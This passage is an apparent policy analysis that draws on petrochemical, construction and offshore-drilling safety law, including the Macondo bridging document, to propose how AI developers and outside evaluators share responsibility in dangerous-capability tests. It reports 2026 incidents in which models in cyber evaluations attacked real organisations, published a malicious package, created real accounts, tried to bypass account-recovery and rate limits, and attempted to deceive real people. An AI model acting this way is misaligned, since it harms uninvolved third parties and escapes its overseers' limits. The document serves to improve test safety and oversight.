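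Even with Sagan's harsher numbers, a second guard helps. Two independent guards who are each 60% effective would stop 84% of attacks, compared with 75% for a single guard. Only adding a third makes protection slightly worse. Two checks of a test environment can therefore be worth having despite some shirking, but much less shirking is tolerable if the checks also share causes of error. In the earlier example, where half of the misses share a cause, two checks are no better than one if each organisation's miss rate rises from 10% to about 18%. Bunn recommends measuring such effects in mock attacks. A developer and an evaluator could similarly plant a fault in a harmless trial run and see who finds it.

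Duplication can also add new dangers. Downer imagines an aircraft that can fly on one engine, but whose engines each have a one-in-ten chance of failing on any flight. One failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. Going from two engines to four makes a total loss of power less likely but an explosion more likely, so the overall risk of disaster rises from about 2.8% to 3.9%. Hiring more evaluators involves a similar trade-off. Each one gives the developer another chance to discover a dangerous ability, but also adds another network that might be open to the internet.

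### Evidence from petrochemical plants

On 23 October 1989, flammable gas escaped from a polyethylene plant at the Phillips 66 chemical complex in Pasadena, Texas, and exploded. The plant made plastic particles that settled into "legs" of the reactor pipe (Bond, 1991, *Explosion at the Phillips’ Houston chemical complex, Pasadena, 23 October 1989*). Maintenance to clear three of the six legs had begun the day before (HSE, the British safety regulator, *Phillips 66, Pasadena, USA. 23rd October 1989*). The gas escaped through an open valve and spread through the plant in seconds (Los Angeles Times, *Phillips Will Pay Record OSHA Fine for Refinery Blast*).

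The explosion and fires killed 23 people and injured more than 130, according to *Implications for Safety and Health in the Petrochemical Industry* (1990), a report to the President by the US workplace safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). OSHA cited both Phillips and a contractor, Fish Engineering & Construction, and proposed penalties of nearly $6.4 million (*OSHA to Step Up Process Safety Program*, Oil & Gas Journal).

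OSHA then paid the John Gray Institute at Lamar University $1.3 million to study contract labour in the industry. The institute surveyed plant managers, 600 direct employees, 600 contract workers and 300 contracting firms, and examined nine plants closely. *Improved Contractor Safety Training Urged* (Oil & Gas Journal, 1991) reports that contractors did 32% of the work hours in normal periods and 54% during turnarounds, when a plant shuts down for major maintenance. Contractors received less safety training than direct employees, although they did some of the more dangerous work, and their training was less effective at preventing injuries.

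Contract workers also reported more injuries. In 1989, 15% of them had an injury that needed a doctor, compared with 9% of direct employees. The gaps were smaller for first aid (20% vs. 16%) and for lost time or light duty (10% vs. 7%). With about 600 people in each group, chance could plausibly explain either of these smaller gaps.

The study's findings about information are more relevant to interfaces between organisations. *Contradictions Seen in OSHA's Safety Study* (Oil & Gas Journal, 1990) reports preliminary results in which 25% of responding managers did not know how many contract workers had died at their plants. Only 1.4% did not know the number for permanent staff. Some plants routinely kept the two workforces apart, partly for safety reasons, but this seemed to cause communication problems that undermined their safety procedures.

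National statistics hid the same information. In *Managing Workplace Safety and Health in the Petrochemical Industry* (1991), Franklin Frazier of the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, testified that contractors' injuries at petrochemical plants were counted under other industries, such as construction. The petrochemical industry therefore looked safer than it probably was. This also made the plants less likely to be inspected, because OSHA chose most of its inspections by industry.

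The Chemical Manufacturers Association objected that the study had shown no link between contractors and major process accidents, and Exxon Chemical's president said that the company's own data showed no link either, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Petrochem Health, Safety Training at Issue* (1991). A union president complained that the study should have concluded that contract work was inherently less safe. The association's objection was reasonable, because a survey of everyday injuries is weak evidence about rare explosions. But the industry's records could not have settled the question, because they left out contract workers and included few near misses.

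A high contractor share of injuries or deaths does not by itself show that contracting causes accidents. Contractors who work 54% of the hours in a turnaround will suffer about 54% of the injuries even if their work is as safe as everyone else's. Contractors also do riskier jobs and have less experience. In the John Gray survey, 45% of contract workers had spent five years or less in the industry, compared with 16% of direct employees, and Foley (2014) notes that other research links a short time at a workplace to a higher risk of injury. The share of deaths is also weak evidence of whose mistakes caused them, because it counts victims. Only four of the 23 people who died at Pasadena were contract workers, but that does not show whether the two companies had coordinated their work properly.

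One of the nine plants suggests that contracting can be safe. Its managers had nearly eliminated differences in safety practices between contract and permanent workers. Contractors had to meet strict safety requirements before bidding. Special personnel trained and often supervised the contractors' employees, who earned wages comparable to permanent staff's. The plant's main contract employees and its permanent workers reported the lowest injury and illness rates in the group. However, nearly 90% of its contract workers had been there since it was built, so their experience may explain the low rates as much as the shared practices do.

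### STAMP and frontier AI

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that the use of system safety engineering in frontier AI remains limited. It names third-party evaluators among the organisations that could help solve the field's open problems.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies three systems-safety methods to a generic AI company whose own staff use an AI agent to write code. One of them, STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis), uses STAMP's ideas to look for hazards before an accident. Analysts map the controllers, the commands they give and the feedback they receive, then work out how each command could become unsafe, for example by coming too late.

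Carlucci and colleagues applied another of the methods to developers' published safety frameworks and to regulation, and found possible boundary gaps within a single company. Four controls had no named owner, including incident reporting and the authority to pause or restrict a model's use. The published material also named who could expand a deployment, but not who could shrink it. They caution that these owners may exist without being public, and that other analysts might map the responsibilities differently.

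The study's map covers only the developer's organisation. This is reasonable for a study of internal use, but it leaves out the interface between the developer and an outside evaluator, which failed in the Irregular tests. A map of an outsourced evaluation would need to show the developer's requirement that the sandbox be offline, the evaluator's action to isolate it, and a measurement sent back to the developer to confirm that the isolation worked. It would also need to show who decides when the two organisations disagree, which is unclear for the 2026 tests.

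## Naming one party in charge

When several firms share a dangerous job, the law often makes one of them responsible for coordinating everyone's safety. This lead party settles disagreements about safety and has to notice when nobody is doing a necessary task. The other firms keep their own safety duties. Which firm leads varies between petrochemical plants, building sites and offshore installations. Even among offshore installations, British and US rules differ on whether the client or its drilling contractor should lead.

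### Petrochemical plants

In American chemical plants, the host employer, the company that runs the process, does most of the coordinating. Under OSHA's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, a rule in force since 1992, the host must review a contractor's safety record before choosing it for work such as maintenance or a turnaround. It must then tell the contractor about the known fire, explosion and toxic-release hazards of the job, explain the emergency plan, control who enters and leaves the process area, and periodically check the contractor's performance. The host must also keep a log of contract workers' injuries, which would have helped the managers in the John Gray survey who did not know how many contract workers had died at their plants.

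The contractor has separate duties under the same rule. It must train its workers, record how it checked that they understood the training, teach them the hazards and the emergency plan, and make sure they follow the plant's safety rules. It must also warn the host about any unique hazards its work creates and any hazards it finds.

When an OSHA inspector finds a hazard at a large site with many employers, the inspector has to decide which of them to cite, or formally charge with a violation. Under OSHA's *Multi-Employer Citation Policy* (1999), inspectors first determine which of four roles each employer had, and one employer can have several. They then decide whether the employer did enough for each role it had.

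| Role | Who has it | What the employer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Creating | The employer that caused the hazard | Avoid creating hazards, even if only other firms' workers are at risk |
| Exposing | An employer whose own workers face the hazard | Fix it if it has the authority; otherwise ask for a fix, warn its workers and protect them in another way |
| Correcting | An employer responsible for fixing the hazard, often because it installs or maintains safety equipment | Take reasonable care to prevent and discover violations, and correct the hazard |
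| Controlling | An employer with general authority over the site, including the power to correct violations or make others correct them | Take reasonable care to prevent and detect violations |

The policy adds no new duties to the law. It has survived numerous court challenges, according to Safety+Health's *Workplace exposure*, and OSHA's website still listed it as the current directive in August 2026.

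The controlling employer is the closest of the four to a lead party, but OSHA asks less of it than of a firm protecting its own workers. The controlling employer does not have to inspect as often as the firm it hired, or know the trade as well. In one of the policy's examples, a general contractor hires a competent electrical firm, inspects the site at suitable intervals and confirms with the firm that the equipment is ready for use. One outlet turns out to have no ground connection, a fault nobody could have seen. OSHA would not cite the general contractor. In another example, a general contractor repeatedly finds a painting firm breaking the rules on fall protection, points this out each time and does nothing more. OSHA would cite that contractor for not using its power to enforce the rules.

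A firm cannot avoid the controlling role by wording its contract carefully. A construction manager's contract may deny it any authority over safety, but if the manager sets the schedule, decides the order of work and resolves disputes between subcontractors, OSHA would still treat it as controlling because those decisions affect safety. An architect who only inspects the work and reports problems to the owner would not count as controlling.

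### Building sites

When a British construction project is likely to involve more than one contractor, *The Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 2015* (CDM) require the client (whoever the project is for) to choose its coordinators. The client must appoint a principal designer and a principal contractor in writing before construction begins.

The principal designer coordinates safety during planning, when a change to the design can remove a hazard before any worker is exposed to it. HSE's *Are you a principal designer?* explains that this must be a designer with control over the planning phase. The principal contractor coordinates safety during construction. It draws up the safety plan, gets the contractors to cooperate, arranges inductions and keeps unauthorised people out. Other contractors must follow both coordinators' directions.

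Under CDM, a client that does not appoint a coordinator must do that coordinator's job itself, so someone is always in charge and the client gains nothing by leaving the role empty. After appointing coordinators, the client must still take reasonable steps to ensure that they do their jobs, allow enough time and money for the project, and tell every designer and contractor what it knows about the hazards. A contractor must not start work until it is satisfied that the client knows about these duties.

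Householders are an exception. Their duties normally pass to the contractor, or to the principal contractor if there is more than one contractor, according to HSE's *Summary of duties under Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 2015 (CDM 2015)*. This is presumably because a roofer knows far more about building safety than the family whose roof is being repaired.

### Offshore installations

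British offshore law gives lead responsibility for safety to whoever controls the installation, known as the duty holder. Under *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, the duty holder for a production platform is its operator. For an installation that does not produce oil or gas, such as a mobile drilling rig, the duty holder is the owner, defined as whoever controls the installation's operation. An oil company that hires a rig therefore does not become the rig's duty holder.

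A duty holder must prepare a safety case, a document that sets out the major hazards and how the duty holder will control them. The safety case must also show that the duty holder manages its contractors satisfactorily. An operator cannot start up a production platform until the regulator has accepted the safety case.

HSE's *A guide to the Offshore Installations and Pipelines Works* (2002) describes how a single duty holder works alongside other employers. Everyone involved, including contractors and visiting helicopter pilots, must cooperate with the duty holder, but the duty holder cannot use this to pass its own responsibilities to them. It must do whatever it can unaided. If the company with the right to extract the oil appoints no operator for a platform, that company becomes the operator. The duty holder also puts a named manager in charge of the installation and makes sure everyone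 on board knows who is on duty.

The American rule puts the operator (the company that runs the oil or gas field) in charge of its contractors' safety, even on a hired rig once the rig is attached to the seabed. eCFR's *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)* requires the operator to evaluate a contractor's safety record, verify its workers' skills, tell it about known hazards and periodically review its work. The two must also agree in writing on safety practices before the contractor starts. One person or position on each facility holds "ultimate work authority", the power to make final decisions. When BOEMRE, then the offshore regulator, introduced the rule in 2010, it said that it intended to hold the operator accountable for the facility's overall safety, including contractors' safety policies. Its successor, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, updated the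 industry standards that the rule relies on in June 2026 but did not change the section on contractors.

### Sharing information and delegating work

All of these systems oblige the parties to share what they know about hazards. OSHA's *Communication and Coordination for Host Employers, Contractors, and Staffing Agencies* recommends that contractors know the site's hazards before they arrive, that the host know what hazards the contractors will bring, and that each know how to contact the other. Under CDM, anyone working under another's control must report anything likely to endanger people. The American offshore rule is more one-sided, because its section on contractors covers what the operator must tell them and leaves warnings from contractors to its general provisions on reporting unsafe conditions.

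A lead party can hire others to do the work, but it has to keep checking on them. It may escape punishment if it checked carefully and still missed something, as in OSHA's example of the ungrounded outlet. Britain's offshore regulations allow a similar defence for some offences, including failures in the independent examination of safety-critical equipment. The accused must prove that it took all reasonable precautions and that someone other than its employees caused the breach.

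### Who controls what in an AI evaluation

An AI evaluation has no equivalent of a site owner who controls everything. The table below shows who typically controls what when the test runs on the evaluator's machines and when it runs on the developer's, then does the same for two tests from 2026. Some entries for the typical cases are inferences, and individual contracts will differ.

| | On the evaluator's machines | On the developer's machines | Irregular's tests for Anthropic | UK AISI's July test |
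|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Developer | Developer | Anthropic | The developers |
| Safeguards | Developer, or evaluator with its permission | Developer | Anthropic | UK AISI switched them off |
| Prompt | Usually evaluator | Usually evaluator | Anthropic | UK AISI |
| Harness | Usually evaluator | Either | Not public | Probably UK AISI |
| Network | Evaluator | Developer | Irregular | UK AISI |
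| Target names | Evaluator | Evaluator | Irregular | UK AISI |
| Logs | Each holds some | Developer, with copies for evaluator | Each held some | UK AISI, perhaps also the developers |
| Off switch | Both | Both | Both | Both |

When a test runs on the evaluator's machines, neither party can judge the risk alone, because the developer controls how dangerous the model is and the evaluator controls what it can reach.

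In every column, both organisations can stop the run, because the developer can stop answering the harness's requests and the evaluator can shut down its machines. But this helps only if the organisation knows that something is wrong. OpenAI could have cut its model off from UK AISI's range, but it first heard about the problem six days after the institute had stopped the runs. Stopping a run also can't undo what a model has already released. The malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 published would have stayed online even if Anthropic had stopped the run a minute later.

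### OSHA's four roles in the Irregular case

OSHA's policy protects workers and does not legally apply to these tests, but the roles it defines help clarify what each company was responsible for.

Anthropic and Irregular both created the hazard. Irregular left the network connected and chose a fictional company whose name matched a real domain. Anthropic supplied a model without its usual filters and told the model it was offline. Irregular was also the party responsible for correcting the hazard, because it ran the network and could close the connection.

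Anthropic fits the role of controlling party better than Irregular does. It decided whether the tests ran, and it stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it saw signs of trouble. OSHA would consider how much control Anthropic exercised in practice as well as its contract with Irregular, which is not public. Irregular could reply that it, rather than Anthropic, had authority over the network, which is the nearest thing to a worksite here. The two companies could have argued about this for a long time, which is a good reason to settle the question before a test.

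Neither company was an exposing employer, because neither employed the people at risk. On a building site, a firm whose workers have to pass an unguarded hole can complain about it and keep them away from it. The companies that Claude attacked did not know a test was happening. This removes a layer of protection that OSHA's policy assumes, so the other parties have to be more careful than their counterparts on a building site.

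Where no specific safety standard applies, OSHA relies on a general duty to keep workplaces safe, and it can cite only employers whose own workers were exposed to the hazard for breaching that duty. If AI testing copied this scheme without adopting a specific standard for isolation, no company in the Irregular case could have been cited.

Whether Anthropic took reasonable care is debatable. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every internet path beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. OSHA expects more frequent inspections where hazards change quickly, and each new model is a new hazard. On the other hand, Irregular was a specialist, and in the ungrounded outlet example, it was enough for the general contractor to ask a competent firm and receive an assurance.

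That standard is too weak for AI testing, because an evaluator that does not know about an open connection will give the assurance in good faith. The lead party needs a measurement as well as the assurance.

### If the developer leads

The developer creates the hazard by training the model. It also decides who may test the model and with which safeguards, and is usually the first to learn how capable the model has become. Because it is involved in every test of its model, it can apply a lesson from one evaluator to all the others. American offshore law puts the oil company in a similar position.

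Anthropic moved partway towards this arrangement when it said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone" and promised more rigorous assurance work with its vendors. It wrote in the spirit of a blameless postmortem, a review that looks for causes without assigning fault, so its statement should not be read as accepting sole responsibility for the harm.

The developer and the evaluator would both do well to act as though nobody else will check the network, because then neither will skip its check in reliance on the other. But two organisations that both feel solely responsible can still give conflicting instructions, so somebody has to decide whose instruction stands.

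The main weakness of putting the developer in charge is that the developer cannot see the evaluator's network. It would have to answer for systems it cannot check, or demand access to them. It might also use safety as an excuse to restrict a test that could embarrass it.

Naming one lead party is harder when developers share a network. Irregular's four customers would all have been lead parties for the same faulty environment. CDM allows several clients to agree in writing that one of them will act as the only client, although the others must still cooperate and share what they know about hazards. AI developers could do the same if they were willing to trust a competitor with the job.

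Putting the developer in charge works badly when the evaluator is a government body, because the developer cannot order that body to close a connection or open its range to inspection. The developer can refuse to supply a model or attach conditions to its use, but it would then be setting the terms of its own evaluation.

### If the evaluator leads

The evaluator is usually in the best position to act quickly because it builds the range, names the targets and can see traffic leaving the network. Once its alarm went off, UK AISI could end its runs without help from OpenAI. An evaluator with several customers can also fix a fault once for all of them. Similarly, under British offshore law, the owner of a hired rig leads no matter who pays for the well.

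An evaluator may not know how dangerous a new model is, and may rely on a judgement it made for weaker models, as UK AISI did. A developer with unpublished results on the model's abilities would need to share them before the test, just as a construction client must share what it knows about a site.

Commercial pressure is another weakness. A private evaluator will find it hard to postpone a test when its customer expects results within two or three days. CDM requires the client to allow enough time, and a developer that hands over the lead should have the same obligation. Putting the evaluator in charge also makes little sense when the test runs on the developer's machines, because the evaluator would be responsible for a network it cannot change.

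The arrangement suits a government evaluator much better than a hired firm. But a clear lead does not guarantee good decisions. In practice UK AISI was already the lead party in July, and its test still resulted in attempts to deceive real people. A British platform operator has to satisfy a regulator before starting production, but the public accounts of UK AISI's test mention no outside body with a similar role.

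### If the party that controls the network leads

The lead could instead be whoever controls the network on which the model's commands run. That would usually be the evaluator when the test runs on its own machines, and the developer when the evaluator works inside the developer's systems. The two organisations would name the lead in writing before the developer grants access. If they did not, the developer would lead by default and would have to either ensure the environment was isolated or withhold the model. This combines the British offshore rule, which assigns responsibility to whoever controls the installation, with the construction rule about missing appointments.

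This is the strongest of the three arrangements. The lead can always close the connection itself, which is the most important precaution in a test that is supposed to be offline. Each network has one lead, however many developers use it. If no lead is appointed, responsibility falls to the developer. This is a sensible fallback because the test cannot start without the developer's model. It also gives the developer a reason to get a lead appointed early, since it would otherwise be responsible for a network it may not be able to see.

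But the network is only one source of danger. In Irregular's tests for Anthropic, this arrangement would have made Irregular the lead, but Anthropic wrote the prompts, which put no systems off limits. Irregular would have needed the right to read the prompts and insist on changes. A lead party therefore needs some authority over what the other organisation controls. OSHA's process safety rule gives the host employer comparable authority, because contract workers must follow the plant's safety rules even though another firm employs them.

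It may also be unclear who controls the network. For example, the evaluator might build its range in the developer's cloud account, where both can change the connection settings. The written appointment would then have to name one of them and stop the other from changing the settings without the named party's agreement. It should also name a person, as the offshore rules do, because someone has to be on duty to respond to an alarm at night.

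When the evaluator is a government body, choosing the lead is easy, but it is harder to provide a fallback if the lead fails to put anyone in charge. If UK AISI failed to do so, OpenAI could not take over a government network. HSE notes that under the offshore fallback, the company holding the extraction rights does not stand in for an operator that can do the job unaided. With a capable government institute, the developer's fallback could similarly be limited to withholding the model until the institute names a responsible person. That would work where developers provide access voluntarily, as they do for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. If a law required the developer to hand over the model, a second public body would have to check that someone was in charge before the test began.

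## Bridging documents and agreement on how a test is set up

A lead party can settle disputes, but each firm still has its own rules. An oil company and its drilling contractor, for example, may both have sensible rules for reporting an accident that send the report to different people. Offshore firms handle this with a bridging document, an agreement that joins two organisations' safety management systems for one job and specifies whose procedure applies to what. After the 2026 incidents, AI developers and evaluators promised similar agreements. They can learn from the 2010 explosion of a drilling rig at the Macondo oil well in the Gulf of Mexico. The rig had a bridging document signed by senior managers from both companies, but it did not help.

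### How two companies write a bridging document

The companies begin by comparing their safety management systems subject by subject, from lifting heavy loads to controlling the pressure in a well. They look for conflicts, where their procedures differ, and for gaps, where neither has a procedure. Gaps are harder to find than conflicts because there are no texts to compare, so the companies are more likely to find them if they first list the dangers of the job and then check which procedure deals with each.

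Next they decide whose procedure prevails. A common solution is to make one system the default and list the exceptions. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, quotes testimony explaining why in its report *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016). A safety manager at Transocean, which ran the Macondo rig, said that a crew can't run two systems on one vessel. Transocean and BP, the oil company in charge of the well, agreed that Transocean's system would govern drilling and that BP would add to it through the bridging document.

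With a default, the companies don't have to negotiate every subject. The danger is that the default system also applies to any subject they forget, even one it has no procedure for.

The companies then name the people who will carry out the agreement and settle emergency procedures, such as who raises the alarm and who takes command. Senior managers sign the document, supervisors brief the crews, and the two companies meet from time to time to review it. BP and Transocean planned quarterly meetings of a joint steering team and kept a log of revisions.

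After Macondo, the American Petroleum Institute (API), the US oil industry's trade association, published guidance on a more technical kind of bridging document. API's *Well Construction Interface Document Guidelines* (2013), also called Bulletin 97, has one part on joining the two companies' systems, one on the plan for the particular well, and one in which the parties acknowledge the result. The first part can stay much the same from job to job, but the second has to change with each well. API wants the document to respect differences in how oil companies and contractors work, and to accompany their general health and safety bridging document without repeating it.

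The U.S. Chemical Safety Board called the bulletin a step forward from what BP and Transocean had done, but criticised it for leaving everything to the companies' discretion. The API bulletin's recommendations are worded with "should" throughout, and a bulletin ranks below what the institute calls a recommended practice. It may no longer be in force, since one seller of standards lists it as withdrawn in February 2024, though another still lists it as current.

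### What BP and Transocean agreed

BP and Transocean's five-page document, dated September 2008, had a central table covering six subjects: fall protection, protective equipment, travel, general safe work practices, incident reporting and diving. In 2012, investigators from the U.S. Chemical Safety Board described all six as personal safety issues, which concern accidents that injure one worker at a time. In its final report, the board reduced the count to five because incident reporting can also cover events such as a loss of control over the well. The document still had no provisions aimed at preventing a major accident such as a blowout, an uncontrolled release of oil and gas from a well.

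Neither Transocean nor BP had a procedure for running or interpreting the test that mattered most on the day of the blowout. Even if the bridging document only had to list exceptions, because drilling already came under Transocean's system, that default left the test without a procedure. BP's own drilling rules also required a bridging document specifically on well control.

BP knew about the hazard that the document left out. In May 2008, four months before the document's date, a presentation to BP's drilling managers in the Gulf proposed reviewing the major hazards with contractors and making a table showing who would manage each safeguard. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found little evidence that BP followed up. In January 2010, BP identified loss of well control as one of its two highest major-accident risks in Gulf drilling. It had a procedure for studying such risks but did not apply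 it to contracted rigs, which accounted for most of its blowout risk.

The companies revised the document four times, according to its log, to deal with matters such as fall protection, scaffolding, electrical safety and a change in who kept the document. These revisions improved parts the document already had. Falls and cuts happen often enough for managers to notice when a rule needs work, but most managers never see a blowout. The steering team might have noticed the omission, but the document set no date for forming the team and gave it no goals for reviewing the safety of well operations.

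The contract between the two companies was also out of date. When BP amended the safety terms in September 2009, the new terms referred to a safety programme that BP had already replaced. The amendment included some requirements on major accidents, but they were not due to apply until September 2010, five months after the explosion.

### A test with no agreed pass mark

A crew drilling a well keeps it full of heavy mud, whose weight holds back the oil and gas. On 20 April 2010, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon rig was preparing to leave the Macondo well so that another rig could finish it later. This meant replacing much of the mud with seawater. Seawater is lighter, so the cement at the bottom of the well would then have to keep the oil and gas out.

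A negative pressure test checks whether the cement can do this while mud is still available to control the well. The crew pumps seawater down the drill pipe to push the mud out of the upper part of the well. It then closes a rubber seal around the pipe so the mud above the seal no longer presses on the well below. Finally, it releases the remaining pressure, shuts the pipe and watches the gauge. If the pressure stays at zero and nothing flows, the cement is holding, but if the pressure climbs, something is leaking into the well.

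At Macondo, the pressure in the drill pipe climbed again each time the crew released it, reaching 1,400 pounds per square inch. This meant the well had failed the test, but members of the Transocean crew attributed the reading to a "bladder effect", in which mud above the seal supposedly transmitted pressure through it. Experts consulted after the accident agreed that no such effect exists.

One of BP's supervisors then had the crew repeat the test on the kill line, a separate pipe running from the rig to the valves on top of the well. Nothing flowed from the kill line for 30 minutes, and the group decided the well had passed. But the drill pipe still read 1,400 psi, and the two pipes should have shown the same pressure because they led into the same well. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concludes that dense fluid had probably plugged the kill line. The crew went on to remove the rest of the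 mud. Oil and gas flowed into the well for almost an hour before anyone noticed, and the explosion and fire killed 11 people and injured 17.

The presidential commission on the disaster found that neither company had internal procedures for running or interpreting the test, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Several immediate causes contributed to Macondo blowout*. The industry and its regulator had no standard procedure either, and no rule required the test. Crews on the Deepwater Horizon had used at least six versions of it in less than three years. The instructions for 20 April did not give the expected pressures, a standard for passing or a plan in case the well failed. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board made the broader point that the two companies had not defined the key limits and controls for drilling this well.

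It was also unclear who decided whether the well had passed. By industry custom, the oil company's supervisor on the rig makes that decision. But the experienced Transocean crew argued that it had passed while one BP supervisor was handing over to another, and the discussion went on until everyone agreed. Seeking consensus probably obscured whose decision it was. Nobody appears to have called BP's engineers on shore for advice. Afterwards, BP and Transocean disputed which of them was responsible for interpreting the test.

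The U.S. Chemical Safety Board warns against assuming that the danger was obvious at the time, because the people on the rig did what made sense to them with the information they had. This is a good reason to agree on a standard before anyone has an awkward reading to explain. One line in the bridging document could have specified that pressure in either pipe means failure, that BP's supervisor decides, and that a failed test goes to the engineers on shore. Under that rule, a clean result from the second pipe could not have overridden a bad one from the first. The crew might still have explained away the bad result, but it would have had to break a written rule to do so.

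Outside testing of AI models had a similar gap before July 2026, since even Hurel and colleagues' list of its risks left out the possibility that a test run in good faith could attack someone uninvolved. A developer and an evaluator could have signed every document then in common use without discussing whether the sandbox was connected to the internet.

### Whether good documents prevent accidents

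There is good evidence that bridging documents are often poor. In February 2010, two months before the blowout, a BP team studied the ones used on contractors' rigs. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the team found that most were outdated or poorly understood, and that many of the contractors' supervisors did not properly understand their own company's safety system, let alone the document linking it to BP's.

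North Sea regulators found similar problems when they audited 11 rigs in 2012 and 2013. The quality of the documents varied, roles were unclear, and the people whose work the documents affected had not checked them well enough. Some oil companies did not audit their drilling contractor's safety system, and others looked mostly at equipment.

The evidence that good bridging documents reduce accidents is much weaker. The two reviews assessed the documents, and the board's account of the reviews includes no comparison of accident rates. Such a comparison would be difficult because blowouts are rare and a company that writes a careful bridging document is probably careful in other ways too.

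Investigators clearly believe that the documents help. After a blowout at an Oklahoma gas well killed five workers in 2018, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board called for Bulletin 97 to cover drilling on land as well as at sea (*Recommendation Status Change Summary*). API's *Onshore Well Construction Interface Document* followed in 2020, as a recommended practice rather than a bulletin. But a recommendation made after an accident is a judgement about what might have helped, and investigators don't have to test it first.

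Paperwork can also take the place of safety work. ISHN, a workplace safety magazine, reported the board's finding that many of the policies BP and Transocean had before the disaster would have satisfied the federal rules introduced in response. An audit by the offshore regulator also found that some companies still emphasized documenting risks over managing them.

The case for bridging documents therefore rests mainly on how they work. Two organisations that have to write down their assumptions side by side may notice that the assumptions don't match. Writing them down takes little effort and is worth doing even without accident statistics to support it. It works only if the writers know how the job will really run and someone checks the statements that could be wrong.

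### What AI organisations have promised

Irregular has promised its customers a process that is meant to document each challenge's setup, assumptions and parameters. Documenting each challenge separately makes sense because one may need an internet connection that another must not have. Recording assumptions is also important because the false belief about internet access was one. Irregular also wants organisations to agree in advance on how they will share sensitive evidence, such as transcripts, after an incident. A bridging document should include that agreement too, because an evaluator may otherwise have to work out what its confidentiality terms allow while a victim waits for answers.

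OpenAI's list of matters to review is the closest thing to an outline for a bridging document. It covers scope, internet access, safeguards, isolation, monitoring and stop conditions, as well as how to identify the riskier evaluations, handle credentials, and notify others of an incident and escalate it. Reviewing these matters with Irregular would have led to the right conversation. But the list leaves out who leads, whose rule prevails in a disagreement, and what evidence each side must produce. Without a requirement for evidence, a developer and an evaluator could discuss isolation and agree that the sandbox is offline when it isn't.

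Anthropic has gone further by asking its outside cyber evaluators to commit to a set of practices, and it resumed their tests on that basis. The practices include using offline sandboxes, checking the sandbox's configuration before every evaluation, and confirming that each challenge has a solution.

These practices are conditions that a client sets for its contractors. They are useful because they are the same for every evaluator and Anthropic follows them in its own tests. But a bridging document should set duties for both parties, and the published practices are nearly all duties for the evaluator. They do not cover what Anthropic must tell the evaluator about a new model's abilities. They also do not cover who checks a prompt that Anthropic has written for someone else's network, although the false statement in the Irregular tests was in Anthropic's prompt.

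### Instructions instead of claims

Anthropic now wants every prompt to set out the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries, and to phrase the boundaries as instructions. For example, a prompt should say "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access".

If the network is open by mistake, the claim becomes false, but the instruction still applies. A model that believes the claim has to find another explanation for the real website it encounters, such as that the website is part of the simulation, which makes attacking it seem acceptable. Anthropic thinks that its false claim may have led Claude to question whether the systems it saw were real. A model given the instruction would still know that it should not go online, even if it found a working connection.

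This change is sensible and easy to make, but it is weak protection on its own. In Anthropic's replays of the Mythos 5 incident, the reminders about scope lost much of their effect within a few turns. *Securing AI testing environments*, guidance the Australian Signals Directorate published in November 2026, warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

The change also removes a written record of the developer's belief about the sandbox. An evaluator who read the old prompts could have spotted the mistake, but "You should not access the internet" suits a sealed sandbox and an open one equally well, so it doesn't show which one the developer believes it is using. Once the claim is no longer in the prompt, it needs to go into the bridging document, where somebody has to prove it.

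A list of networks is also not enough to define a test's scope when the internet connection is deliberately left open. UK AISI's prompt included such a list, but OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol registered accounts with outside internet providers and tried to bypass an account-recovery process and request limits. The model also used a public service to expose a server that held attack code, although the setup did not work. UK AISI considered these actions unsanctioned because they involved real accounts and services outside the range and the task did not require them.

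The model had permission to use the internet to find tools, but nobody had told it whether it could open an account to do so. A better scope would list what the model may and may not do. For instance, it may download published tools but may not create accounts, use credentials it finds outside the range, put anything online or contact anyone. Models may still break such rules, but the monitoring system and the people on duty can use the rules to judge what counts as a violation.

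### White papers and standards so far

In August, Irregular promised a white paper on best practices for running cyber evaluations safely, including standards for internet access, and OpenAI said it would take part. As of early December 2026, Irregular does not appear to have published the paper. The delay matters because Irregular has worked with four major developers and knows better than any of them how their arrangements differ.

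Governments have moved faster. In October 2026, three US agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which contains ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents. It recommends giving agents instructions that clearly identify the task's scope and restrictions. It also recommends limiting network access, where possible to a strict list of approved addresses, and sending any necessary traffic through a monitored gateway. It advises organisations to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently, so an open connection can do harm even if a model has no reason to look for it.

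The American document is the closest thing yet to a joint standard, but it was government agencies that wrote it together. It defines an incident partly by whether an agent's actions compromised limits that "the operator" had imposed. In Irregular's tests for Anthropic, one company wrote the prompt and the other ran the network, so both or neither could claim to be the operator. A developer and an evaluator that want to follow the American practices would first have to decide which of them carries out each practice.

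NAAIMES, the international network of government institutes, has a guide for outside evaluators that dates from July 2026, before the Irregular incidents became public. The guide is mainly about getting sound results.

Britain is at an earlier stage. The UK AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute tightened its internet controls, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed the design of its tests before resuming most of its evaluations at the end of September. These changes apply to one evaluator's practice. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published in October, the institute says it will work with developers on best practice that could later inform formal standards, and that it is not trying to impose requirements.

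### A bridging document for one cyber evaluation

Developers and evaluators can write their own bridging documents before a standard exists. Suppose an evaluator runs a capture-the-flag challenge on its own machines. The developer supplies a new model with its misuse filters off and writes the prompt. Both want the test to be offline, and the evaluator is the lead party because it controls the network.

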